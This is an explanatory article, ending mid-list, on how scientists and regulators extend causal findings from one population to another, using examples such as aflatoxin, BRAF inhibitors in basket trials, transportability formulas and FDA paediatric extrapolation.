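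The method is weakest at the stages that nobody compares. Researchers assumed that mutations turn into tumours in human livers roughly as they do in rat livers, because related species usually share such processes. They hadn't observed this stage in people after a controlled dose of aflatoxin. This is simple induction again, applied to one stage instead of the whole chain, and it is a reasonable bet only if they have judged correctly which stages vary between species. With TGN1412, researchers had compared the antibody's binding site in humans and monkeys, but not the cells that carried it.

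Parkkinen and Williamson, in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, use TGN1412 to make the same point, but they think Howick and colleagues are too pessimistic. Much of the pessimism comes from failed attempts to predict an effect from a mechanism alone. Someone who extrapolates has already seen the effect in the study population, and often has some weak evidence from the target population as well. The two sources of evidence can make up for each other's weaknesses. Hepatitis B might explain why people exposed to aflatoxin got more liver cancer, but it can't explain the tumours in rats. The rat result might not apply to people, but the tests on human cells make that less likely. Khosrowi adds that the human correlation held up when researchers allowed for hepatitis B. The case against aflatoxin is convincing because all this evidence supports the same conclusion, although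 the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether it escaped the circle.

### Extrapolating without tracing the mechanism

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2005 that the claim that a result carries over to a target is an empirical hypothesis. Steel objected that this doesn't explain how to support the hypothesis when researchers can't fully study the target. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010), Guala called Steel's method the best analysis so far but suggested that some extrapolations may not need it.

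Early research on heart disease may be an example. A 1913 report linked high blood cholesterol to clogged arteries in rabbits fed cholesterol. Researchers then got the same result in many other species, though not in rats or dogs, before they knew much about the mechanism. When species that differ in many ways give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of any one of them. Parkkinen and Williamson call this robustness reasoning. They warn that it can't rule out something peculiar to humans unless researchers also compare some of the mechanisms.

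Whether a species resembles humans depends on which effect is being studied. Compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and its manufacturer largely gave up on it. The biochemist Akira Endo kept working on it and found that rat livers respond by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. Compactin did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys, so dogs were a good model for the effect of a statin even though they were a poor one for the effect of a fatty diet.

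The human side of a comparison often rests on extrapolation as well. Scientists usually piece together what textbooks call a human mechanism from experiments on mice, cell lines and purified proteins. In the aflatoxin research, they used human cells and blood samples in place of a living human liver. To check each of these extrapolations by comparing mechanisms, researchers would need to know still more mechanisms, and early in a research programme they may not know any. In practice they treat an extrapolated result as a partly justified hypothesis and keep testing it. This is sensible in research, but a doctor may have to decide about a patient before the next test is finished.

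### When nobody in the target has had the treatment

Aflatoxin was also a favourable case because people had already eaten it, some already had liver cancer, and researchers wanted to know what had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, nobody in the target population has had the treatment yet. Khosrowi writes about economics and public policy, but a new drug raises the same difficulty.

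Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region and a government wants to know whether they would work in another. The nets protect people only if they are hung properly, and in some places people use them for fishing. If nobody in the new region has a net, its health records can't show whether people will hang them or whether hanging them prevents malaria. Researchers can still test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. This evidence may be unreliable, but it gives some information about the mechanism without revealing the effect on malaria, so the original trial is still useful.

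Researchers could also hand out some nets in the new region. Khosrowi thinks this is circular, because it means trying the treatment in the target. That is true if they then count malaria cases. But if they only check a month later whether the nets are hanging, they learn about one stage and still need the trial for the rest. Similarly, giving elderly volunteers a single dose of a drug can show how quickly they clear it from the blood, but not how many will be alive in five years.

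### Reweighting a trial to fit the target

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", listing what could go wrong with an extrapolation but not what would justify it. Their formal theory of transportability states the justifying assumptions explicitly for cases where researchers have done an experiment in one population and can only observe the other.

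They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. Let $x$ be the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ a person's age group. $P$ describes Los Angeles and $P^*$ New York, and $do(x)$ means that researchers set the treatment instead of just recording who takes it. If the treatment acts the same way at each age in both cities, then

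$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The formula takes the result for each age group from the trial and weights it by that group's share of the target. The same weighting works for the benefit of a treatment. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in young people and 2 points in old people. In a trial that is 80% young, the average benefit is

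$$0.80 \times 10 + 0.20 \times 2 = 8.4 \text{ points}$$

In a target population that is 25% young, it is

$$0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 2 = 4.0 \text{ points}$$

The 10 and the 2 come from the trial, and only the age shares come from the target. Nobody in the target has to take the treatment, so the calculation seems to avoid the circle.

### Where the circle returns

It does so by assuming that the 10 and the 2 are also correct in the target. Suppose the old people there are frailer and clear the drug slowly, so that it lowers their chance of recovery by 4 points. The true average is then

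$$0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times (-4) = -0.5 \text{ points}$$

The treatment does slight harm, but the formula still gives a benefit of 4.0, because neither the trial results nor the age shares have changed.

Khosrowi explains why this is hard to check. Populations can differ in how common a characteristic is, in how strongly it changes the effect, and in whether the mechanism exists there at all. Reweighting corrects only for how common it is. Write the benefit as

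$$\text{benefit} = b + gW$$

where $W$ is 0 for a young person and 1 for an old one. In the trial $b$ is 10 and $g$ is −8. The formula adjusts for the number of people with $W = 1$ and assumes that $b$ and $g$ stay the same. In the frailer population $g$ is −14. To discover that directly, researchers would have to measure the benefit in both age groups there, and they would then have the answer without the trial.

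Measuring more characteristics helps only if they are the right ones. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that researchers recorded language skills instead of age. If 70% of fluent speakers in Los Angeles are old, but only 30% in New York, where people learn the language younger, then with the benefits above, fluent speakers gain an average of 4.4 points in Los Angeles and 7.6 in New York. Language skill doesn't change how well the treatment works, but the same skill level indicates different ages in the two cities, so results for each skill level don't carry over.

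Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible by drawing a diagram of the causes and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. In the example, the reweighting is valid because age is marked and recovery isn't. If every variable is marked, the trial can't contribute anything, and researchers have to work out the effect from the target's own data. If those data are enough, Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect "trivially transportable", which is the formal version of redundancy.

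Most useful cases lie in between. Pearl and Bareinboim also give a formula for when $z$ is a stage between treatment and outcome, such as the level of a drug in the blood:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(x))$$

Suppose that 60% of treated patients in a trial recover if their blood level is high and 20% if it is low, and that 90% reach the high level. Overall, 56% recover. A short study in elderly people finds that only half of them reach the high level. Their predicted recovery rate is

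$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

The prediction needs both studies, because the short study didn't measure recovery and the trial included no elderly people. Having data from the target population therefore doesn't always make the original study redundant. The prediction also assumes that elderly patients recover as often as trial patients with the same blood level, which blood levels can't show.

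Recent statistical papers make much the same point about reweighting. *Comparing randomized trials* (2026) lists the conditions for carrying an effect from one trial's population to another's. Among people with the same measured characteristics, the effect must not depend on which trial they belong to, and everyone in the target population must have a counterpart in the trial that supplies the result. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) calls the assumption that researchers have measured everything relevant untestable, though they can test part of it by checking whether untreated people in the target population do as well as similar people in the trial's control group. This check can reveal a possible problem, but it can't show that the two groups would respond alike to treatment.

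Researchers can also give a range instead of a single figure. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) does this by limiting how far outcomes in the target may differ from those of similar people in the trial. In a simpler version, if researchers are confident that the benefit in each age group is within 3 points of the trial's figure, the average benefit in the target is between 1 and 7 points. But the 3-point limit doesn't come from the data, so researchers still have to justify it from what they know about the treatment's mechanism in people like those in the target.

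How much of that knowledge they need depends on what they want to conclude. Khosrowi (2021) points out in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* that showing a treatment has some effect in the target takes weaker assumptions than showing how large the effect is. It also depends on who is in the target. In the example, old people made up a fifth of the trial but make up three quarters of the target, so an error of 1 point in the estimate of their benefit would shift the trial's average by 0.2 points and the target's by 0.75. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the group that the trial studied least. Since trials often exclude people with other illnesses, the old people who enrolled were probably fitter than those a doctor will treat.

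## Does a cancer drug work wherever its molecular target appears?

Some cancer drugs block the effect of a particular mutation, and the same mutation can occur in tumours of the skin, bowel, lung or brain. If the mutation makes all these tumours grow in the same way, a drug that works in one of them should work in the others. Since about 2012 researchers have tested this prediction in many cancers at once, an unusually direct check on extrapolating from a shared mechanism. Some drugs have worked almost wherever their target appeared, but others worked well in one cancer and hardly at all in another with the same mutation.

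### Driver mutations and basket trials

Most mutations in a tumour don't affect its growth. Driver mutations are the ones that do. A driver can be common in one cancer and so rare in others that nobody could recruit enough patients for a separate trial in each.

In a basket trial, researchers give one drug to patients with different cancers that share a molecular alteration, and each cancer is a "basket". These trials usually have no comparison group. Researchers count responses, which for most solid tumours means that the combined diameter of the measured tumours shrinks by at least 30%. Tumours rarely shrink that much untreated, so even a small trial can show that a drug has some effect, though not whether patients live longer.

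If enough kinds of tumour respond, a regulator may grant tissue-agnostic approval, which covers any tumour with the alteration, whatever organ it arose in. Doctors can then prescribe the drug for a kind of cancer that no trial patient had.

### BRAF V600E in melanoma and bowel cancer

BRAF is a protein in a chain of signals that tells cells to divide. The chain can start at EGFR, a receptor on the cell's surface:

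$$\text{EGFR} \to \text{RAS} \to \text{RAF} \to \text{MEK} \to \text{ERK} \to \text{cell division}$$

BRAF and CRAF are two of the three RAF proteins. The V600E mutation leaves BRAF permanently switched on, so the cell keeps dividing without the upstream signals that normally activate BRAF. About half of melanomas have a mutation at this position, as do roughly one in ten bowel cancers.

Vemurafenib blocks the mutant BRAF protein. *Improved Survival with Vemurafenib in Melanoma with BRAF V600E Mutation* (Chapman, Hauschild and colleagues, 2011) compared the drug with chemotherapy in 675 patients. According to *Advances in Personalized Targeted Treatment of Metastatic Melanoma and Non-Invasive Tumor Monitoring*, about 48% of patients responded to vemurafenib and 5% to chemotherapy, and after six months 84% of the vemurafenib group were alive, compared with 64% of the chemotherapy group.

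There were good reasons to expect the same in bowel cancer. The mutation appears in early bowel growths and can produce bowel tumours in mice, so it seems to be a driver there too. *BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* reports that vemurafenib had stopped bowel cancer cells from multiplying in the laboratory and had slowed tumours in animals. But in *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib in Patients With Metastatic BRAF-Mutated Colorectal*, Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015) gave the drug to 21 patients, and only one responded. Half of the patients got worse or died within about two months. They had as much of the drug in their blood as melanoma patients did, so the dose wasn't the problem. Two other BRAF inhibitors also did poorly. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* gives response rates of 11% in nine bowel cancer patients on dabrafenib and 0% in 18 on encorafenib.

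### How EGFR restarts the pathway

In 2012 two research groups explained most of the difference. René Bernards and colleagues at the Netherlands Cancer Institute switched off genes for signalling enzymes in bowel cancer cells, looking for any whose loss would make vemurafenib work. *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) reports that the search led them to EGFR. Blocking BRAF sets off feedback that activates EGFR, and the cells go on dividing. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so this doesn't happen in them. When the researchers added EGFR to melanoma cells, those cells became resistant too. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between EGFR and resistance, because the researchers created the suspected difference themselves and got the expected result.

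Corcoran, Ebi and colleagues (2012), in *EGFR-mediated re-activation of MAPK signaling contributes to insensitivity of BRAF mutant colorectal*, traced the signal downstream of EGFR. Vemurafenib kept ERK activity low in melanoma cells. In bowel cancer cells, ERK activity fell at first, then recovered through RAS and CRAF to between a quarter and a half of its original level within 24 hours. They also held EGFR responsible, but explained its role differently because they saw no increase in EGFR's own activity. They suggested that EGFR had been active all along and that vemurafenib removed inhibition of its signal to RAS.

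Either way, the obvious treatment was to block both EGFR and BRAF. Doctors had little reason to try this before 2012, because some studies had suggested that cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR, doesn't work in bowel cancers with a BRAF mutation. That makes sense if the mutation keeps BRAF, which is further down the signalling chain, switched on even when EGFR is blocked.

The first results in patients were poor. Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, added cetuximab to vemurafenib and saw one response in 26 patients, though about half had some shrinkage and many had already taken an EGFR antibody. The larger BEACON trial was more successful. Tabernero, Grothey and colleagues (2021), in *Encorafenib Plus Cetuximab as a New Standard of Care for Previously Treated*, report on 665 patients whose cancer had progressed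 after earlier treatment:

| Treatment | Response rate | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Cetuximab with chemotherapy | 1.8% | 5.9 months |
| Cetuximab with encorafenib | 19.5% | 9.3 months |
| Cetuximab with encorafenib and a MEK inhibitor | 26.8% | 9.3 months |

Encorafenib alone had produced no responses in 18 patients, and cetuximab with chemotherapy produced almost none. About one patient in five responded to encorafenib and cetuximab together, as the laboratory work would suggest. But most patients still didn't respond, so EGFR can't be the only obstacle.

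In the BREAKWATER trial, researchers gave encorafenib and cetuximab with chemotherapy to patients who had not yet had treatment for advanced disease. Median survival was 30.3 months, compared with 15.1 on standard care, according to *Encorafenib, cetuximab, and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-mutated colorectal cancer* (2025). Serious side effects were somewhat more common (46.1% compared with 38.9%). The FDA granted accelerated approval, an early approval that depends on further evidence, in December 2024, according to MD Anderson Cancer Center's *Triple therapy regimen significantly improves survival in BRAF V600E-mutated metastatic colorectal cancer* (2025). Full approval followed in February 2026, 14 years after the laboratory discovery.

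### Cells without the mutation

BRAF inhibitors can strengthen the signal to divide, instead of blocking it, in cells whose BRAF is normal. RAF proteins work in pairs, and if RAS is active, a drug molecule attached to one member of a pair can switch on the other. Researchers call this paradoxical activation.

The drug can also stimulate abnormal cells in patients. Five of the 21 people in Kopetz's trial developed new squamous cell cancers of the skin during treatment, and doctors could cut most of these out. In other studies, many of these skin tumours had RAS mutations, as one would expect if the drug had stimulated abnormal cells that were already there. Adding a drug that blocks MEK, the next step in the signalling chain, makes these tumours less common.

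If a tumour lacks the BRAF mutation, a BRAF inhibitor could make it grow faster, so the patient needs a test for the mutation before taking the drug.

### What a pooled response rate hides

Hyman and colleagues also gave vemurafenib alone to patients with several other cancers. The table shows the five baskets for which they report separate response rates. One basket combines Erdheim–Chester disease and Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, related rare diseases in which certain immune cells build up in the body. The last column gives estimates calculated from the trial's counts by the method explained below.

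| Cancer | Responses | Observed rate | Estimate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdheim–Chester or Langerhans-cell histiocytosis | 6 of 14 | 43% | 37% |
| Non-small-cell lung | 8 of 19 | 42% | 38% |
| Anaplastic thyroid | 2 of 7 | 29% | 29% |
| Bile duct | 1 of 8 | 13% | 22% |
| Bowel | 0 of 10 | 0% | 15% |
| All five | 17 of 58 | 29% | – |

Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that vemurafenib helps about three in ten patients with the mutation. None of the bowel cancer patients responded, and if their true response rate were 29%, that would happen only about 3% of the time:

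$$(1 - 0.293)^{10} \approx 0.03$$

The pooled rate also depends on who enrolled, as with carotid surgery. If 40 bowel cancer patients had enrolled instead of 10, and still none had responded, the pooled rate would have been 19%.

Hyman and colleagues avoided this by analysing each basket separately, but a single basket has very few patients. No responses among ten patients is compatible with a true response rate as high as 31%, and one response among eight is compatible with any rate from under 1% to 53%.

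Partial pooling is a compromise. Statisticians estimate each basket's rate mainly from its own patients, but pull it towards the average of all the baskets, and they pull small baskets further than large ones. In a simple version, the estimate for basket $j$ is

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{y_j + k m}{n_j + k}$$

where $y_j$ is the number of responses, $n_j$ the number of patients, and $m$ the average rate, here 0.293. The number $k$ sets how many patients' worth of weight the average gets. If $k$ is zero, each basket stands alone, and if $k$ is huge, every basket gets the pooled rate. Statisticians usually estimate it from how much the baskets differ. A rough estimate for these five is 9, and the table uses 10, so the figure for bowel cancer is

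$$\frac{0 + 10 \times 0.293}{10 + 10} \approx 0.15$$

Later results test two of these estimates. The lung basket grew to 62 patients, and *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer With BRAF V600* reports a response rate of 37.1%, closer to the partly pooled 38% than to the original 42%. For bowel cancer, the four small studies of BRAF inhibitors given alone have a combined response rate of about 3%. Compared with that rate, partial pooling moved the bowel cancer estimate from slightly too low to much too high.

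It went wrong because the method treats the baskets as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect any particular basket to do better or worse than the rest. By 2015 researchers did have a reason to expect bowel cancer to do worse. Some newer methods allow for the possibility that a basket differs from the others, so that one with very different results borrows less from them. But the statisticians Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn warned in 2013 that a trial with only a few baskets contains little information about whether borrowing is appropriate. In this trial, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if all five cancers had the same true response rate. The laboratory evidence about EGFR and the failure of Kopetz's trial are better grounds for leaving bowel cancer out of the pool than the five counts are.

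The same model can predict the response rate for a cancer that nobody in the trial had. The estimate is 29%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 60%, and even that range is too narrow because the model treats $m$ and $k$ as known. If a new cancer shares the mutation, it is quite likely that some patients will respond, but a doctor would have little idea how many.

### Targets that worked across cancers

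Drugs that block TRK proteins are the best example of drugs that work wherever their target appears. In a few cancers, one of the NTRK genes breaks and joins another gene, and the fused gene makes a TRK protein that is always on. A 2018 report on one of these drugs, larotrectinib, covered 55 patients with 17 kinds of tumour, ranging from infants to people in their seventies, and 75% of them responded. That is only about three patients for each kind of tumour, so the FDA was relying heavily on the shared mechanism when it approved the drug later that year for any solid tumour with such a fusion.

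Pembrolizumab is an antibody that releases a brake on T cells so that they can attack tumours. Some tumours have mismatch-repair deficiency, which means they can't repair certain copying errors in their DNA. These tumours accumulate many mutations and make abnormal proteins that T cells can recognise. In a small 2015 study of bowel cancer, pembrolizumab produced responses in four of ten patients whose tumours had the defect and in none of 18 whose tumours didn't. In 2017 it became the first drug to get tissue-agnostic approval, based on a 39.6% response rate in 149 patients with 15 kinds of cancer. Most of the patients had bowel cancer, but the response rate was slightly higher among the others, at 46%.

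This success varied by cancer type. In 2020, Marabelle and colleagues reported on 233 patients with mismatch-repair-deficient cancers other than bowel cancer. Overall, 34% responded, but the rate was 57% in cancer of the womb lining and 18% in pancreatic cancer, and none of the 13 patients with brain tumours responded. A pooled rate can hide cancer types in which a drug works poorly, even when the drug deserves its approval.

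### Tissue-agnostic approvals up to late 2026

The National Cancer Institute's *Drugs Approved to Treat Solid Tumors Anywhere in the Body* lists most of these drugs. The table groups them by target and gives the year of each drug's first US tissue-agnostic approval for that target.

| Alteration | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Mismatch-repair deficiency | Pembrolizumab (2017), dostarlimab (2021) |
| NTRK fusion | Larotrectinib (2018), entrectinib (2019), repotrectinib (2024) |
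| High number of mutations | Pembrolizumab (2020) |
| BRAF V600E | Dabrafenib with trametinib (2022), except in bowel cancer |
| RET fusion | Selpercatinib (2022) |
| High level of the HER2 protein | Trastuzumab deruxtecan (2024) |

FDA's *Oncology (Cancer)/Hematologic Malignancies Approval Notifications* lists no new target of this kind between September 2025 and June 2026. The most recent changes concern drugs already in the table. Selpercatinib, which blocks the product of another fused gene, received full approval in July 2026. *Summer 2026 FDA oncology roundup* (Mohta, 2026) reports a response rate of 47% in 75 patients, with responses in bowel, pancreatic, breast and several other cancers.

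The basis for pembrolizumab's approval for tumours with many mutations is less settled. T cells should also recognise these tumours more easily, but McGrail and colleagues found in 2021 that a high mutation count predicted responses in some cancers and not in others, including breast and prostate cancer. A doctor quoted in *The biggest FDA decision drops in 2026 so far* (Mohta, 2026) said this approval had been converted to full approval by April, but HMP Global Learning Network lists an FDA approval for previously treated tumours of this type in October.

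Dabrafenib blocks BRAF and trametinib blocks MEK. In June 2022 the FDA approved the pair for solid tumours with the BRAF V600E mutation that had progressed after earlier treatment, if patients had no satisfactory alternative. Scrip's *Novartis Scores Its First Tumor-Agnostic Label For Two Nearly Decade-Old Cancer Drugs* notes that the evidence came partly from a large basket trial. In the supporting trials, 41% of 131 adults responded. But the label excludes bowel cancer because of its known resistance to BRAF inhibition. Blocking MEK as well doesn't overcome that resistance. In an earlier study, only 12% of 43 bowel cancer patients responded to the pair.

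The review *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* describes the drugs' efficacy as "broad but histology-modulated", meaning that it depends on the tissue. The FDA's decision fits that description. The agency extended the result to cancers with few or no patients in the trials, but excluded the one where both patients' results and laboratory work gave a specific reason for doubt.

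In draft guidance from October 2022, the FDA advised companies seeking tissue-agnostic approval to combine a biological rationale with clinical results from a range of cancers. It has also asked companies to study more kinds of tumour after approval. The FDA doesn't always extend results from some cancers to others with the same target. Zenocutuzumab acts on tumours with fusions of the NRG1 gene. The FDA first approved it for lung and pancreatic cancers with these fusions, then separately for bile duct cancer with the same fusions in May 2026.

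### Could anyone have told in advance?

In the BRAF case, Corcoran and colleagues saw the difference between melanoma and bowel cancer by measuring ERK activity in cells over a day. ERK sits near the end of the chain, so this is the kind of downstream comparison that Steel recommends. Researchers could in principle have made it before treating any bowel cancer patients.

But they would have had to know what to look for. The earlier laboratory tests had been encouraging, partly because vemurafenib does slow bowel cancer cells. In Corcoran's experiments, the drug reduced the number of melanoma cells, while the bowel cancer cells kept multiplying, only more slowly. An experiment that tested only whether the drug had some effect would have missed this difference. CancerNetwork reported in 2012 that the strength of the EGFR feedback had surprised its discoverers too. They looked for an explanation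 because the drug had already failed in patients.

Even with the explanation, it is hard to predict which other cancers will resist. A high level of EGFR in a tumour does not reliably predict failure. Many lung cancers have plenty of EGFR, yet vemurafenib works in more than a third of lung cancers with the mutation. Kopetz and colleagues also found no link between the amount of EGFR in bowel tumours and response, but only one patient responded, so they could hardly have detected a link.

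The successful targets suggest other patterns. TRK fusions usually seem to be a tumour's main driver, and TRK is a receptor at the top of the signalling chain, so no receptor above it can restart the signal as EGFR does. Pembrolizumab acts on the immune system, so its effect depends less on how a tumour's own signals are wired. These explanations are reasonable, but people arrived at them knowing which drugs had succeeded. HER2 is also at the top of the chain, yet when Hyman and others tested the HER2 blocker neratinib in patients with HER2 mutations, some breast cancers responded and no bowel or bladder cancers did.

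The table of approvals can't show how often a shared target is enough for a drug to work, because it leaves out drugs like neratinib and vemurafenib that worked in some tissues and failed in others. The basket trials do support using a shared target to choose which cancers to test together. Whether to treat an untested cancer on that basis depends on the patient's alternatives. Someone with a rare tumour and no other options may reasonably accept a drug with an uncertain chance of working, while someone with an effective standard treatment would be giving up a known benefit for it.

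## When do regulators extend trial results to people outside the trials?

Regulators have to decide about untested patients group by group. The FDA did this when it approved cancer drugs by mutation. Long before that, it was extending adult results to children under a 1994 rule. Trials in children are slow to recruit and expose them to risk, which is hard to justify if adult results are already enough to answer the question. But without some evidence in children, doctors may give them the wrong dose or a drug that doesn't help them.

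### How regulators compare children with adults

The current international rules are in E11A, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), and the FDA issued it as *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation*. Before extending a result to children, a company has to compare them with the people already studied in three respects:

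- **The disease.** Companies compare its causes, its course and how doctors diagnose it. Most heart failure in adults has different causes from heart failure in children. But dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both, so results can carry over for that form alone.
- **What the body does with the drug, and what the drug acts on.** Children absorb and clear many drugs differently, and the drug's target may be more or less common in their tissues.
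- **The response to treatment.** If a receptor doesn't exist in the first six months of life, a drug that acts only on that receptor won't work in young babies.

For the third comparison, companies can use results from other drugs for the same disease, which is a practical way out of the extrapolator's circle. Even if no child has taken the new drug, children may have taken five similar ones. Their responses provide information about the target population without making the adult trial of the new drug redundant.

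Regulators used to sort these decisions into full, partial or no extrapolation. E11A replaces the labels with a continuum, on the grounds that similarity is not a yes-or-no question. The less a company knows about how children will respond, the more it has to measure in them:

| What is still uncertain | What the company studies in children |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing, because there is already robust clinical information | Possibly nothing new |
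| Which dose gives children the same blood levels as adults | Blood levels |
| Whether the same blood level has the same effect in the body | Blood levels and a biomarker, such as a hormone level, that tracks the benefit |
| Whether children benefit, where a control group isn't feasible | Outcomes in treated children, judged against a preset threshold or outside data |
| Whether children benefit, where only a direct comparison will settle it | Outcomes in a randomised trial |

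Even the randomised trial in the last row can be smaller than an adult one, because a company may propose a looser standard of statistical significance or combine the children's results with adult data. Combining the data has the same weakness as pooling baskets in a cancer trial. Suppose half of adults respond to a drug, but only 30% of the 40 children in a trial do. If statisticians count the adult data as 40 patients, the combined estimate for children is 40%. If they count it as 400, the estimate is 48%, and the children's own results hardly affect it. Under E11A, companies should therefore always report the children's results separately too.

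Regulators once generally refused to extrapolate safety findings to children. The E11A guideline now allows it, except for harms that wouldn't appear in adults, such as the slowed growth that corticosteroids can cause in children.

### Partial-onset seizures

The FDA used to require at least one controlled trial in children for each new drug against partial-onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. It dropped the requirement in stages. *Drugs for Treatment of Partial Onset Seizures* (2018), a draft, covered children aged 4 and over. The agency lowered the age to 2 in the 2019 version and to one month in the 2024 version.

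The FDA had three kinds of evidence. The biology of these seizures appears similar in adults and children, excluding children with certain severe epilepsies such as Lennox–Gastaut syndrome. In earlier trials, children's seizures had become less frequent on treatment, much as adults' had. The agency also reanalyzed trial data on eight approved drugs and found that the relationship between seizure frequency and the amount of drug in the blood was similar in adults and in children aged 4 and over.

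These drugs work in a variety of ways, but the FDA's conclusion applies to any drug approved for partial-onset seizures in adults. So the extrapolation depends on the disease being similar in adults and children, rather than on how the drug works. The agency also relied on experience, having seen adult results carry over to children for one drug after another. A ninth drug could still be an exception, but assuming its results will carry over is much safer than it was for the first.

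Companies now have to find the dose that gives a child the same exposure as an adult, meaning the same amount of drug in the blood over time. Scaling the dose by weight usually gives too little, because small bodies clear most drugs faster for their size. A common first estimate is

$$\text{child's dose} = \text{adult dose} \times \left(\frac{\text{child's weight}}{70 \text{ kg}}\right)^{0.75}$$

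For a 20 kg child and an adult dose of 1,000 mg, the formula gives about 390 mg. Scaling by weight alone would give 286 mg, which would make blood levels about 27% too low. Babies need a further correction because their livers and kidneys are immature. The formula is only a starting point, so companies must measure blood levels in patients from one month to 16 years old and adjust the doses. They should then generally treat at least 100 children for six months or more to look for harm, though without a control group.

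The evidence is thinnest for the youngest patients. Pellock and colleagues (2012), whose review the FDA cites, found that five drugs had consistent effects in adults and in children aged 2 to 18, but there were too few trials to judge children under 2. The FDA later extended its conclusion to babies because their seizures are recognisable and look very similar to those of older patients. A trial by Novotny and colleagues (2010) provides some evidence against this. They tested topiramate, which works in adults and older children, in 149 infants whose seizures other drugs hadn't controlled, and it was not significantly better than placebo. The trial was short and seizures in infants are hard to count, so it may have missed a real effect. But a company following the 2024 guidance wouldn't run a trial that could show whether its drug works in infants.

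### Antidepressants in children

Antidepressants are an example of how extending adult trial results to children can go wrong. Most modern antidepressants block the protein that removes serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells. Children have the same protein, and doctors diagnose their depression by much the same symptoms. Cipriani and colleagues (2018) combined 522 trials in adults and found that all 21 antidepressants studied were more effective than placebo. But Cipriani and colleagues (2016) combined 34 trials of 14 antidepressants in children and adolescents and found that only fluoxetine was clearly better than placebo.

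The other drugs may still have some effect in children. Bridge and colleagues (2007) found that 61% of young patients with depression improved on antidepressants and 50% on placebo. When so many improve on placebo, a small trial can easily miss a real benefit. There were also far fewer trials in children than in adults, and many adult trials of antidepressants fail to show a benefit too. In a later review, Hetrick and colleagues (2021) found that several newer antidepressants do reduce symptoms in young people, but by too little to matter much to most patients. Either way, anyone who had assumed that children would benefit as adults do would have been too optimistic about most of these drugs.

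The harms also differed by age. The FDA pooled 24 short trials in children and adolescents and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo, or about one extra case for every 50 patients treated. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In adults over 24, the agency found no such increase. It has required antidepressants to carry a prominent warning since 2004.

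Matching blood levels wouldn't have revealed any of this. In epilepsy, the FDA could show that a given blood level reduces seizures by a similar amount in children and adults. For antidepressants, the link between blood level and improvement is weak even in adults. Researchers also have no biomarker that reliably tracks recovery, and they know much less about what causes depression. So the FDA has generally asked for trials in children, with some flexibility for closely related drugs. When it approved escitalopram for adolescents in 2009, it relied on one successful trial of escitalopram and another of citalopram, which contains the same active molecule mixed with its mirror image.

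### How often adult results stand in for trials in children

Dunne and colleagues (2011) reviewed 166 drugs that companies had studied in children at the FDA's request between 1998 and 2008. The agency extrapolated efficacy fully for 14.5% of them and partly for 68%. Sun and colleagues (2018) found that from 2009 to 2014, the shares of drugs with full extrapolation and with none had both risen to about a third. As regulators learned more about particular diseases, they seem to have moved many of them from partial extrapolation to either full extrapolation or none. In the earlier period, the agency had already changed its approach for 19% of the conditions studied.

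Dunne and colleagues also found that 61% of the drugs for which the FDA extrapolated gained a new use in children or in a new age group, compared with 34% of the rest. These figures don't measure how often extrapolation is correct, because the FDA extrapolates where it already expects a drug to work, and then asks for less evidence. To find the error rate, researchers would have to run full trials in children after approval for a fair sample of these drugs, but extrapolation is meant to avoid those trials.

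### Ivacaftor and the rat thyroid cells

In 2017 the FDA went further and accepted a laboratory test in place of patients' results. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease in which CFTR, a protein channel that lets chloride out of cells, is missing or faulty, so thick mucus clogs the lungs and pancreas. More than 2,000 mutations in the CFTR gene are known, many found in only a handful of people. Ivacaftor, made by Vertex Pharmaceuticals, holds the channel open for longer. The FDA first approved it in 2012 for people with a mutation called G551D, whose channels reach the cell surface but rarely open.

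To test another mutation, researchers follow these steps:

1. They put a human CFTR gene with that mutation into thyroid cells from a rat, which make no CFTR of their own.
2. They grow the cells in a sheet and measure how much chloride crosses it.
3. They add ivacaftor and measure again.
4. They express both results as a percentage of the chloride transport in cells with normal CFTR.

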